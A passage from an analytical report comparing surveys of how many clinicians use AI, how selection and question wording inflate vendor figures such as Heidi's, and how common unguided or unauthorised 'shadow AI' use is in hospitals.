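Whether someone has ever used AI is the clearest comparison, because "never" leaves little room for interpretation. In a sample of 1,823 with the NHS rate of 90%, about 182 people would never have used AI, but Heidi's sample had at most 36. The odds of having used AI (users divided by non-users) are 9 to 1 at the NHS rate and 49 to 1 at Heidi's 98%. In the selection formula, *k* multiplies the odds, so selection alone could explain the difference if users were 49/9, or about 5.4, times as likely to answer as non-users. A *k* of 5.4 seems plausible for a survey that an AI company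 advertised on its own website, though nothing shows that selection was the only cause.

The gap in frequent use is much wider. For selection alone to explain it, frequent users would have to be about 12 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The wording probably explains some of the gap. A nurse who uses AI three times a week counts toward Heidi's 86%, but she might not say she uses it "often".

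The gap on career length may arise partly because the NHS sample had a larger share of people who had never used AI, who are unlikely to say that it is prolonging their careers. If none of them said so in either survey, the share agreeing among people who had used AI rises from 63% to 70% in the NHS survey and from 73% to about 74% in the global survey. That narrows the gap from ten points to about four. The same adjustment narrows the gap on guidance from 18 points to about 12, and the wording of the two questions could account for much of the rest.

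The list of possible answers may have mattered most for documentation. The NHS results separate documentation from referrals and letters, and from chasing test results. If the global questionnaire offered "documentation" as one broad category, a GP whose main burden was referral letters would have chosen it. The questions about AI concerns also seem to have differed, since the global percentages for four concerns add up to 215% and the NHS percentages for three add up to 93%. Global respondents could evidently choose several concerns, while NHS respondents either had fewer choices or made fewer.

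Excluding trainees probably doesn't explain why the NHS figures for AI use are lower. In the global survey, the least experienced clinicians were the least likely to use AI daily, so leaving trainees out should, if anything, have raised the NHS figures.

The NHS survey is an imperfect benchmark too. Firmin-Guion doesn't describe its method, and neither Lagonsin nor Robinson explains how Censuswide found its respondents. Polling companies usually draw on online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions and may be more comfortable with new software than their colleagues. If so, fewer than 90% of NHS professionals have used AI, and *k* would have to be larger than 5.4 for the global survey to reach 98%. The true figure for the other countries could also be higher or lower than Britain's.

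Heidi could separate some of these causes with data it may already have. If the 25 countries include Britain, it could publish the British answers from the global survey next to the Censuswide results. If 86% of the British volunteers also use AI frequently, that would rule out country as an explanation and leave recruitment and wording.

### What a company survey can still do well

Vendor surveys have advantages. Heidi has users in most of the world and could collect answers from nurses, psychologists and pharmacists as well as physicians, whereas a national medical association mainly reaches its own country's doctors. Heidi also published quickly, releasing results by mid-July from a survey taken in May. Speed matters because last year's figures on AI use may already be out of date, although the American Medical Association took about as long to publish a survey that it closed in February.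 Vendors may also ask questions that others overlook, such as whether clinicians think AI will keep them in their profession for longer.

A sample full of AI users is an advantage for some purposes, such as when a hospital wants to know what bothers people who use these tools every week. Heidi's respondents also named hallucinations and accuracy as their leading concern, a result that a company selling AI-written notes had no obvious reason to emphasize.

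The survey can also show that some clinicians use AI at work with no guidance, but not how common this is. Around 1,500 respondents said they do, about 650 of them in Australia. Even if they were all Heidi customers, an Australian regulator would have reason to ask what those 650 are doing with patients' information. But the regulator couldn't work out how many others are in the same position by multiplying 85% by the number of clinicians in Australia.

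Comparisons within the sample, such as the higher rate of daily use among experienced clinicians (62% versus 51%), may be more reliable than the overall percentages, but only if selection worked the same way for both groups. Older doctors who are wary of AI may never visit Heidi's website, for example, while younger ones look around it out of curiosity. In that case, the experienced clinicians in the sample would be unusually keen on AI, and the gap would partly reflect who came to the site.

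Asking respondents whether they use Heidi would help with most of this. If 83% of the non-customers also lacked guidance, the suspicion that Heidi had mainly surveyed its own users would matter much less. Heidi may have asked, or may be able to match the answers to customer accounts if respondents left an email address, but its July announcements don't separate customers from non-customers.

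## How many clinicians use AI by other measures

Heidi found that 86% of its respondents used AI daily or several times a week. Other surveys of clinicians have found rates from 16% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from what each survey counted. Their results can be used to check Heidi's only after they are sorted by how often respondents used AI, which tools counted and which clinicians answered.

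### Three choices behind an adoption rate

In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians, whose members are mostly hospital doctors, asked those working in the UK how often they used AI tools in clinical practice. Of the 571 who answered, 16% used them every day, 15% weekly, 6% monthly and 33% rarely, while 30% never did. The adoption rate among them is therefore 16%, 31%, 37% or 70%, depending on whether adoption means using AI daily, at least weekly, at least monthly or at all.

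The choice of which tools to count matters about as much. *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows* reports that 76% of clinicians in Elsevier's 2025 survey had used an AI tool, but only 48% had used one for work. In Elsevier's next survey, 49% used AI at work. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of AI users often used tools made specifically for clinical work. If "AI users" means the 49% who used AI at work, only about 17% of all respondents often used a clinical AI tool.

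The rate also depends on who counts as a clinician. Elsevier's release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), gives rates of 57% for physicians and 41% for nurses. The overall rate of 49% is exactly halfway between them, which suggests that Elsevier weighted the two professions equally, as HIT Consultant reports it did in 2025. The world has more than twice as many nurses as doctors, so weighting the professions by their actual numbers would lower the overall rate to about 46%. Leaving nurses out would raise it to 57%.

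AI use can vary more by country than by profession. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, 71% of clinicians in China used AI for work, compared with 36% in the United States, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Clinicians’ AI usage and optimism grows despite concerns around trust and reliability*.

### How 72% became 81%

The American Medical Association has published enough about its 2026 survey to show how such choices produce the figure people usually quote from it, that 81% of American physicians use AI.

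Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, the association asked physicians which of 17 listed uses of AI, such as summarising research or drafting replies to patients' messages, were currently part of their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% named at least one use, 19% said they used none and 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The 81% is the sum of the 72% and the 9%.

On its chart, the association labels the 81% as physicians reporting "any awareness or use" of AI, but in its opening summary it writes that over 80% "currently use AI in a professional context", which its data don't support. Some of the unsure physicians may well use AI without realising it, for instance through a feature of the patient record system, but others may not use it at all. On its method page, the association defines explicit use as naming at least one item from the list, so its adoption rate is 72%.

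The summary also describes the 2026 figure as double the share in 2023, when 38% named a use. Physicians had no "unsure" option that year, so the fair comparison is between 38% and 72%, which is still nearly double. The trend since 2024 is harder to read:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
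| Reported no use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of physicians who named a use rose by 24 points, while the share who were unsure fell by nine. The association acknowledges that some physicians may have started using AI and others may have learned that software they already had contained it. It also lengthened the list from 15 uses to 17, which gave physicians two more ways to count as users.

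Of the 1,692 physicians in the full sample, 350 (about a fifth) did not answer this question. The rate for the whole sample would be 57% if none of them used AI and 78% if all of them did. The actual rate is probably much closer to 72% than to either extreme. The association gives no response rate for the survey as a whole, so it is also hard to say how well the full sample represents American physicians.

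The 72% also doesn't measure how often physicians use AI. A physician who has AI translate an occasional leaflet counts the same as one whose AI scribe drafts every note. The association did ask how often physicians used AI outside work, and 64% said daily or several times a week. The share of Heidi's respondents who reported using AI that often at work was 22 percentage points higher.

### Daily and weekly use in the United States

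Two American surveys did ask how often respondents used AI at work. Doximity, an online network for medical professionals that also offers AI tools, surveyed its physician members in March and April 2025 and again between November 2025 and January 2026. The share using AI in their practice rose from 47% to 63%. For many of its results, Doximity combines the two rounds, which gives 54% of 3,151 physicians. Because use grew rapidly between the rounds, the combined figure doesn't describe use in either one.

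Doximity's figure for daily use has the same problem. It reports that 37% of physicians used AI at least daily, again across both rounds. Among physicians who used AI, it reports that the share using it at least daily rose from 64% to 74%. Multiplying each share by the adoption rate for its round gives about 30% of all physicians in spring 2025 and about 47% the following winter.

A survey that recruited clinicians differently got a result very close to Doximity's. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the research firm Ipsos recruited 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels and questioned them between 11 and 14 March 2026. Forty-eight per cent used generative AI at work at least once a day, another 24% used it at least once a week, and 13% never used it. Even a random sample of 355 people would give the daily figure a margin of error of about five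 points, so the close match with Doximity is partly luck.

Heidi's threshold of several times a week falls between daily and weekly use, so the comparable American rate is between 48% (daily) and 72% (weekly). Heidi's survey found 86%, which is at least 14 points higher. If American rates held in Heidi's 25 countries and selection bias explained the whole difference, frequent users would have been at least 2.4 times as likely as other clinicians to answer the survey.

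The American surveys agree less well on how many physicians use AI at all. The rate is 63% in Doximity's winter round, 72% in the medical association's survey and 91% in Ipsos's, counting every doctor who didn't answer "never". The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. A physician asked whether she is using AI in her practice might say no, then recognise her translation tool on a list of 17 uses. Ipsos also let doctors report using AI only a few times a year, and some who chose that answer would presumably say no to a yes-or-no question.

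Doximity acknowledges that its sample has limits. It surveyed its own members in 15 specialties, which did not include radiology, emergency medicine or general surgery. Its most prominent figure, 94%, combines physicians who use AI with those who are only interested in using it.

The surveys also differ on the pace of growth. Wolters Kluwer reports that the share of doctors who never used AI at work fell from 43% to 9% in a year. Elsevier emphasises a 23-point rise in use at work since 2024, but nearly all of that rise had happened by spring 2025, when the figure was 48%. It was 49% in the next survey, run from late 2025 to early 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*. Growth may have been faster in the United States than elsewhere. Elsevier may also have tightened its question, since it described the 2025 group as people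 who "have used" AI for work and the 2026 group as those who "use" it.

### Lower rates in Britain

British surveys from 2025 found much less use than the American ones. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that a team led by Charlotte Blease found 25% of GPs using generative AI in clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier. The team surveyed 1,005 GPs, according to its paper, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports that 28% of 2,108 GPs in a separate survey used AI tools to help with their work.

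Both GP figures are close to the 31% of physicians who used AI at least weekly in June 2025. They are also close to the 29% in an older study by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science, supported by the General Medical Council, the UK's medical regulator. The council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that this was the share of nearly 1,000 doctors who had used some form of AI in the previous twelve months.

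Doctors with no interest in AI had as much reason as anyone to open the two royal colleges' surveys, which is an advantage over a survey with AI in its title. The GPs' college put its AI questions in a general survey of its members, and the physicians' college also asked about obesity, smoking and sustainability. However, the physicians' college emailed 18,808 people and got 571 responses, or 3%. A response rate that low leaves plenty of room for bias, though its direction isn't obvious.

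All of these British figures are at least a year old, and the physicians' survey is best treated as a baseline from before the recent growth. In Heidi's NHS survey a year later, only one third of respondents used AI often. If "often" means something like weekly, regular use in Britain may not have risen much since 2025.

### Who uses an AI scribe

Estimates are lower again for AI scribes. The often cited figure of 40% of Australian GPs comes from a poll by newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. In *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*, Wisbey (2025) reports that 22% of respondents were using AI scribes in their general practice in August 2024 and 40% in November 2025, but does not give the number of votes.

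A May 2026 survey by the education company Healthed and the trade paper The Medical Republic found that 18.7% of 1,535 GPs personally used an AI scribe when consulting, a lower figure than in the earlier newsGP poll. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to wording. The newsGP poll asked doctors about scribes "in your general practice", which can mean their own work or their clinic. In a clinic of five GPs where two use a scribe, all five could truthfully answer yes, which would give 100% adoption, while a question about personal use would give 40%.

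Later reports left out this ambiguity. By March 2026, *New AI progression rolls out for GPs* (Wisbey, 2026) said around 40% of GPs used scribes in their daily practice, although the poll question did not specify daily use. In September, Information Age attributed a figure of over 40% to the college.

In The Medical Republic's survey, about 56% of the GPs who used a scribe ran it in at least 60% of their consultations. These heavy users made up roughly one in ten of all the GPs surveyed.

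Doximity found that American physicians' use of scribes and other voice-based documentation tools rose from 20% to 29% between its two rounds. The American Medical Association found that 28% used AI in its nearest category, which covers billing codes, charts and visit notes. In Ipsos's survey, 44% of doctors named scribes among their uses of AI. If Ipsos put that question only to doctors who used AI, the rate among all its doctors would be about 40%.

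Philips' *AI in practice* (2026), which reports on a survey of 2,011 health professionals in ten countries, gives no overall adoption rate. In the survey, 40% used AI to transcribe clinical notes, and 48%, probably including many of the same people, used a chatbot as a "buddy" to discuss ideas about work. Philips surveyed about 200 people in each country, and its global averages appear to count every country equally, so the Netherlands affects them as much as India does. Fierce Healthcare's *Clinicians report AI use expands patient capacity, boosts efficiency* gives a transcription figure of 52%, which probably comes from the American edition of the report.

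In Britain, 57% of the GPs who answered the royal college's questions about how they used AI said they used it for clinical notes and documentation. That is about 16% of all the GPs surveyed, and some of them may have typed their notes into a chatbot instead of using an AI scribe.

Heidi's figure for scribes was 70%, far higher than in any of these surveys and nearly four times the Australian rate for personal use. The comparison is imperfect because Heidi surveyed many professions in many countries, but it also recruited respondents through its own website, which could explain much of the gap.

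The main results look like this side by side:

| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Jan–Feb 2026 | 1,342 US physicians | At least one of 17 uses in their practice | 72% |
| Doximity | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US physicians, second of two rounds | Currently use AI in their practice | 63% |
| Wolters Kluwer | March 2026 | 355 US doctors and nurses | Frequency of generative AI use at work | 48% daily, 13% never |
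| Elsevier | Late 2025–early 2026 | 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries | Use AI at work | 49% |
| Philips | Feb–April 2026 | 2,011 health professionals in 10 countries | Use AI to transcribe notes | 40% |
| Royal College of Physicians | June 2025 | 571 UK physicians | Frequency of AI use in clinical practice | 16% daily, 30% never |
| Royal College of General Practitioners and Nuffield Trust | 2025 | 2,108 UK GPs | Use AI tools to help with work | 28% |
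| Uppsala University and partners | 2025 | 1,005 UK GPs | Use generative AI in clinical work | 25% |
| newsGP, as reported by Wisbey | Nov 2025 | Australian GPs, number not given | AI scribes "in your general practice" | 40% |
| Healthed and The Medical Republic | May 2026 | 1,535 Australian GPs | Personally use a scribe for consulting | 18.7% |

### Counting consultations instead of asking people

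Every figure in the table relies on what people remember and choose to report. Software logs avoid that problem because an AI scribe's servers record each session. But estimating the number of clinicians from a vendor's consultation totals requires an assumption about how often each clinician uses the product.

Heidi's British figures show how much depends on this assumption. According to The Medical Republic, the company says it supports 1.8 million NHS appointments a month and that "one in two UK GPs" use it. The Royal College of General Practitioners has more than 54,000 members, a rough guide to the number of GPs. If 27,000 of them used Heidi and accounted for all 1.8 million appointments, each would use it about 67 times a month, or three times per working day. The true average would be lower, because some of those appointments were presumably in hospitals.

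The same total would also fit a much smaller group of heavy users. A GP who used the scribe in 20 consultations a day would reach about 420 a month, so fewer than 4,300 such GPs, or about 8% of the college's membership, could account for all 1.8 million appointments. The log data are also compatible with the "one in two" figure, but only if it includes many light or lapsed users.

An employer could get a better estimate from its own records. A hospital that logs each clinician's sessions could calculate the share of its clinicians who used an approved scribe in a given week. That share would leave out anyone who used only a chatbot on their own phone, so it would be a minimum for the share using any AI.

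### Whether the most experienced clinicians use AI most

In Heidi's survey, daily AI use was higher among clinicians with 21 or more years in practice (62%) than among those with five years or less (51%). Heidi also reported that veteran clinicians were the most likely to recommend AI to colleagues. HIT Consultant called this a complete reversal of the usual pattern, in which younger staff take up new technology and older staff resist it.

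In Doximity's data, by contrast, AI use falls with age. Its 2026 compensation report found that 73% of physicians in their thirties used AI daily or weekly, compared with 52% of those in their sixties, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (2026). In Doximity's separate adoption surveys, the decline was more gradual. More than 61% of physicians aged 30 and under used AI in their practice, compared with 57% of those in their thirties and forties, 55% of those in their fifties, and a lower share of those over 60.

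Some of the conflict may come from the groups each company compared. A doctor with 21 years in practice could be 48, an age at which Doximity found almost no drop in use. Heidi's veterans may include many people in their late forties and fifties, whereas the compensation report's sharpest contrast is with physicians in their sixties. This could explain why Heidi found no decline with experience, but it would not explain the 11-point rise Heidi found.

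The mix of professions could produce such a rise on its own. Suppose that 65% of doctors and 45% of other clinicians use AI daily at every career stage. If doctors made up 85% of Heidi's veterans but only 30% of its newcomers, 62% of the veterans and 51% of the newcomers would use AI daily, even though experience made no difference. These figures are invented, but Ipsos did find that doctors used AI daily more often than nurses (52% against 44%). Heidi could rule this out by publishing the career-stage results for doctors alone.

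The type of tool may also matter. A senior GP who uses an AI scribe in every clinic would almost automatically count as a daily user, but a junior hospital doctor who looks up drug doses with a chatbot three times a week would not. Heidi reported career-stage figures only for daily use, while Doximity's compensation report combined daily and weekly use, so the junior doctor would count as a user only in Doximity's figures.

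Chance is a less likely explanation. Heidi's announcements don't give the size of the two groups, but an 11-point gap would be just large enough to rule out chance if each group had about 155 randomly chosen people, and in a sample of 1,823 each probably had more. Recruitment through Heidi's website is a more serious possibility.

Doximity's compensation report also gives little support to Heidi's explanation that veterans turned to AI because they had lost the most time to paperwork. In that report, 26% of physicians in their thirties said AI was reducing their workload, compared with 14% of those in their sixties. The claim that experienced clinicians lead adoption holds for Heidi's respondents but probably not for American physicians. These surveys don't settle whether it holds for nurses or in other countries.

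### A defensible range for each definition

The evidence supports the following estimates for the first half of 2026. They are judgements, not statistical intervals, and most rely on American surveys because those are the most recent.

| Definition of adoption | Defensible range | Main evidence | Heidi's global survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used AI at work | 80–90% of clinicians in the US and Britain | Wolters Kluwer 87%, Heidi's NHS survey 90% | over 98% |
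| Use AI at work now, at any frequency | 63–72% of US physicians, about half of doctors and nurses worldwide | Doximity, American Medical Association, Elsevier | not published |
| Use AI at work at least weekly | 65–75% of US clinicians | Doximity's compensation report 66%, Wolters Kluwer 72% | 86%, at several times a week |
| Use AI at work daily | 45–50% of US clinicians | Doximity about 47%, Wolters Kluwer 48% | 51% of newcomers, 62% of veterans |
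| Personally use an AI scribe | about 20% of Australian GPs, 28–44% of US physicians | The Medical Republic, Doximity, Wolters Kluwer | 70% |
| Regularly use AI made for clinical work | about 17% of doctors and nurses worldwide | *Clinician of the Future 2026* | not published |

The range for having ever used AI starts at 80%, lower than both of the results it is based on, because online panels probably attract people who are comfortable with software. The worldwide estimates are less certain than the American ones because a few countries with very high or very low use could change them by several points. Use has been rising, so a survey taken now would probably give higher figures in most rows.

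Heidi's results are above the range wherever the table allows a direct comparison, and the gap is widest for scribes. Its finding that 57% of clinicians call AI a consistent part of how they work is more believable as a general figure, at least for the United States. "Consistent" is vague, but 57% falls between the American rates for daily and weekly use, about where one would expect it.

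## Working without guidance and breaking the rules

A clinician can use AI without guidance and break no rules, or have a detailed policy and ignore it. Reports on AI in hospitals often call both "shadow AI", but the term properly means using AI tools at work that the organisation has not authorised. Using AI without guidance is a much broader category, and it includes situations that call for different responses.

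### Five situations at work

A physiotherapist at a private clinic with six staff uses a chatbot to put her exercise plans into plain English. The owner has never mentioned AI and the clinic has no policy on it, so she isn't breaking any rule.

A ward nurse at a large hospital uses the same chatbot for patient leaflets. The hospital put an AI policy on its intranet in March, while he was on leave, and he has never seen it. If the policy bans chatbots, he is breaking it without knowing.

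A dermatologist may have read her hospital's policy on AI scribes and still have no guidance when the software she uses to view photographs of moles gains a button that summarises the patient's earlier letters. Alex Tyrrell, the technology chief of Wolters Kluwer's health division, warns in Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) that such buttons may not have gone through the usual vetting. He adds that IT departments usually approve a tool for one purpose only. A doctor who uses an approved scribe to draft a reply to a complaint could also be outside the policy.

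A hospital pharmacist has an approved tool that summarises patient records. Her managers told the whole department to use it, but nobody trained the staff to check a summary against the record.

A junior doctor works at a hospital that provides its own chatbot and forbids staff to put patients' details into personal accounts. He knows the rule, but at the end of a night shift he pastes a patient's history into his personal chatbot app because it writes better discharge summaries than the hospital's.

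Only the junior doctor is clearly in breach. The dermatologist's case depends on how her hospital wrote its policy. If staff may use only the tools on an approved list, she can't use the new button until someone adds it. If the hospital bans certain tools and allows the rest, she can. *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization’s needs* (Henry, 2025), from the American Medical Association's news service, advises health organisations to spell out in advance when staff can use AI.

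### What 518 hospital staff said about unauthorised tools

The main evidence on shadow AI in health care comes from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which had the research firm CITE Research question 518 people at American hospitals and health systems online in December 2025. About half were "providers", the American term for people who deliver care, and the rest were administrators. The results come from Wolters Kluwer's own publications and from press reports:

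| | Clinicians | Administrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 256 | 262 | 518 |
| Have used an unauthorised AI tool | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Have used one for direct patient care | – | – | about 10% |
| Main reason for use: faster workflow | 45% | over 50% | 50% |
| Main reason: curiosity or experimentation | 26% | 10% | – |
| Main reason: better functions, or no approved tool | 27% | nearly 40% | about a third |
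| Help to develop AI policy | 9% | 30% | – |
| Aware of the main AI policies | 29% | 17% | – |

EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that another 40% had come across an unauthorised tool at work but had not used it. The two groups together make up the 57% in Fierce Healthcare's headline, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. That figure is a poor measure of how many people use such tools, because a dozen people could have "encountered" a chatbot that only one doctor uses.

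The figures on reasons come from only about 38 clinicians (15% of 256), so the 45% who wanted a faster workflow were about 17 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the 45% figure would have a margin of error of 16 points.

The 10% figure for direct patient care is also uncertain, because it could be a share of all respondents or only of those who had used unauthorised tools. A tenth of all respondents is about 52 people. Only about 38 clinicians had used an unauthorised tool, so at least 14 of the 52 would have to be administrators, which is possible if some administrators also treat patients. A tenth of the roughly 88 people who had used unauthorised tools is about nine.

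Healthcare Brew reports that shadow AI arises most often when an employer has no suitable tool to offer. The clinicians' answers do little to support this. In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), 24% of the clinicians who had used unapproved tools said they mainly wanted better functions than the approved tools had. Healthcare Dive reports 27% for better functions and a lack of approved products combined. If both figures come from the same question, about one clinician in the survey blamed the lack of an approved tool. Most of the others presumably had an approved tool but preferred another, or were curious.

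Clinicians with less than five years' experience were about as likely to have used an unapproved tool as clinicians overall (14% compared with 15%).

Administrators were three times as likely as clinicians to help write AI policy, yet only 17% of them were aware of the main policies, compared with 29% of clinicians. Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, suggested to Healthcare Dive that clinicians had come across rules for AI scribes and assumed they knew the whole policy. But 30% of administrators help write policy, so if only 17% are aware of it, some who help write it must be unaware of it. A simpler explanation is that "aware of the main policies" was one step on a scale. Fierce Healthcare reports that administrators were slightly more likely to be "very familiar" with their organisation's policies, which may have been the next step up. In that case, more than 29% of clinicians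 knew something about the rules.

### Why 83% and 17% can both be true

Heidi's finding that 83% lacked guidance and Wolters Kluwer's that 17% had used unauthorised tools seem to conflict only if the two surveys measured the same thing. On the strict reading of Heidi's figure, which counts people with no guidance, no policy and no recommended tool, the five clinicians above would probably answer like this:

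| Clinician | Works without guidance | Has used an unauthorised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist, no policy | Yes | Probably no |
| Nurse, policy he hasn't seen | Yes | Probably no |
| Dermatologist, tool not covered | No | Depends on the hospital |
| Pharmacist, approved tool but no training | No | No |
| Junior doctor, forbidden tool | No | Yes |

The two groups barely overlap, because an employer has to set a rule before anyone can knowingly break it, and a hospital that sets one has given its staff at least some guidance. Both surveys can also misclassify people, as the nurse's case shows. Heidi would count him as having no policy although he has one, and Wolters Kluwer would not count him as a rule-breaker even if his hospital bans the chatbot.

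Heidi's 83% and Wolters Kluwer's 17% add up to 100 by coincidence. The 17% of Heidi's respondents who had guidance are a different group from the 17% of Wolters Kluwer's respondents who had used an unauthorised tool.

The surveys also covered different people. Wolters Kluwer's respondents, half of them administrators, worked for American hospitals and health systems, which are more likely than small clinics to have a policy. Heidi's respondents came from 25 countries, and nearly all used AI.

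Some people will have denied breaking rules even in an anonymous survey, so the true rate of unauthorised use is probably above 17%. But dishonesty is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 17% and 83%. If the true rate among clinicians were 83%, fewer than one in five of those who had used unauthorised tools would have admitted it.

Survey results can depend heavily on the word "unauthorised". In Philips's 2026 survey, 64% of clinicians said they used personal AI tools when those at work didn't meet their needs. The figure for the United States was 72%, according to Fierce Healthcare. That is more than four times the share who admitted to unauthorised use in Wolters Kluwer's survey. Employers may accept personal tools, or may never have considered them. Some respondents may also have described what they would do if the tools at work fell short.

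### How many clinicians have clear rules

Doximity, the American network for doctors, published a newer survey on 12 November 2026. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians used AI daily, and Doximity's headline added that few had clear rules for it. According to *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026), 28% of doctors reported clear institutional policies on AI. Yesil doesn't name Doximity or quote the question, but the article appeared a day later and describes the same findings.

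If more than half of physicians use AI daily and only 28% have clear policies, at least 22% must use it daily without a clear policy. The true figure could be as high as the whole daily group. The other 72% of physicians may still have a policy, since the nurse, the dermatologist and someone with a badly written policy could all say that theirs was not clear.

Vaidya also reports that physicians are moving beyond administrative tasks and using AI for everyday clinical decisions, such as searching the medical literature. This could leave more of them in the dermatologist's position. A hospital that wrote its policy when it bought an AI scribe may have covered recordings and consent thoroughly but left out tools that answer questions about treatment.

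Yesil concludes that physicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can write the rules. Doximity's own earlier figures cast some doubt on this. Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) combined answers from spring 2025 and the following winter. Only 8% of respondents said that their institution's AI decision-making process was clear and that they understood its policies, while another 47% called the process "still evolving". Between that report and the November survey, the share with clear rules rose from 8% to 28%, and daily use rose from 37% to over 50%. Part of the rise in clear rules may come from the wording, because the earlier question also asked about understanding. Still, these figures are consistent with employers having started far behind and now catching up.

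Other American surveys also find that most clinicians lack clear rules. In a Wolters Kluwer survey from late 2025, only 32% of physician assistants (who examine and treat patients under arrangements with doctors) said their workplace had clear guidelines for using AI safely (Physicians Practice, 2026). In a survey by the healthcare insights company Inlightened, 57% of physicians used AI, and HIT Consultant reports that most worked without formal guidelines from their organisation.

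Clinicians who know that rules exist may not know the parts they need. In its March 2026 survey of doctors and nurses, Wolters Kluwer found that 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of AI output. Only 22% said their organisation had policies on how responsibilities were divided between the clinician and the tool. Nurses knew the details better than doctors.

All of these figures come from staff, not employers. The nearest figure from organisations is in a 2025 IBM study, cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Operating in the dark*. It found that 63% of the organisations surveyed had no AI governance policies. IBM looked at many industries, so the rate in health care could be quite different. The share of organisations without a policy can also differ from the share of clinicians without one. If a hospital with 5,000 clinicians has a policy and ten small practices don't, ten of the 11 employers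 lack one but nearly all of the clinicians are covered.

Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that most health organisations now had a large language model they were comfortable with and had been clearer about its limits. Lamb called shadow AI "much less of a problem now". Lamb's clients are probably larger and better organised than the average employer, but this account fits the rise in Doximity's figures. It fits the 83% less well, unless Heidi's respondents mostly worked for smaller employers or had not noticed what their employers had done.

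### Approved tools without training

The pharmacist's situation may be the most common of the five in large hospitals. In January 2026, KLAS, an American firm that surveys users of health software, began a survey of 12 organisations that use Epic, a widely used patient record system, according to HLTH's *KLAS Report Finds AI Adoption at Epic Health Systems Improves EHR User* (2026). Pennic (2026) reports in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* that fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who used AI tools agreed that they had received adequate training in handling AI-generated content.

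This result is useful because it mostly concerns AI within the employer's own record system. The hospital chose the tools and switched them on, so shadow AI can't explain the lack of training. The online description of Pennic's article reports the finding as "75% of clinicians without guidance", but some of those clinicians had received training and were neutral about it or found it too short. The same phrase describes 83% of Heidi's respondents, who apparently had no policy or recommended tool.

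Philips found a similar shortage worldwide, with 70% of clinicians calling AI training unavailable, inadequate or inconsistent. The figure was 77% in the United States and, according to a British release (Philips, 2026), 74% in the UK. These figures count a hospital that offers no training the same as one that trains its day staff well and its night staff late. Even so, a large majority in each case found something wrong with what their employer provided.

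Hospitals may lack guidance too. In KLAS's *Epic AI*, based on answers from about 28 Epic customers, most said Epic gave them the support they needed. But for some AI tools, they felt they were writing their own guides to governance and training, and they wanted clearer advice on what to check and monitor. A manager can't easily teach a pharmacist to verify a summary if the supplier hasn't explained where summaries tend to go wrong.

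### Initiative or unmanaged risk

People who accept that most clinicians lack guidance disagree about whether this is a problem. One view is that competent professionals normally use new tools without guidance. A doctor doesn't need a hospital policy on textbooks before looking up a dose in one. Law and professional rules already require her to keep patients' information confidential and to treat them with proper care, and she is responsible for what she signs, even if an AI drafted it.

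The strongest point in favour of this view is that doctors who put off using AI until a committee reports may spend another year of evenings on paperwork, and few of them have a say in what the committee decides. Physicians Practice cites a survey in which 81% of respondents were frustrated with how their organisations handled AI and 71% had little or no influence over the choice of tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* contrasts doctors' own adoption with slow official rollouts, citing a survey of 1,000 physicians in which 67% used AI daily. The survey was run by Offcall, a physician-founded company that publishes information on doctors' pay. Andy Fanning, who runs the healthcare company Optura, told Healthcare Brew that shadow technology was at its core "an unmet need".

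The opposing view is that even a careful clinician can't control some risks. The junior doctor can read the discharge summary and correct it, but he can't inspect the company's servers or find out who sees the text he pasted. He has a duty of confidentiality not to disclose a patient's history without good reason, but knowing this doesn't help him find out whether a particular account keeps the text or uses it to train a model. An employer can settle that in a contract with the company.

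An employer can also notice patterns. If an AI scribe occasionally drops the word "not", each of 400 doctors might correct it once and forget about it, while a hospital that collected their corrections would see a fault. If the company behind a tool lost patients' data, a hospital that didn't know its staff used the tool couldn't warn anyone.

The two sides disagree most about how well clinicians catch errors. Tyrrell and Fanning both told Healthcare Brew that false information worried them less than privacy, because health workers know that AI makes things up and check its output. But Bonis, Tyrrell's colleague at Wolters Kluwer, told Healthcare Dive that tools fail in many ways and that people at the point of care may miss the errors, even when a human is supposed to check.

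Many of those who warn about unmanaged risk also sell products meant to reduce it. Wolters Kluwer offers hospitals an AI version of its reference tool UpToDate. Doximity has sold its AI suite to more than 190 health systems and expects tighter hospital governance to help its business, according to *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026). The argument about servers and contracts is sound whoever makes it, but these companies' financial interest is a reason to want evidence that unguided use does more harm than guided use.

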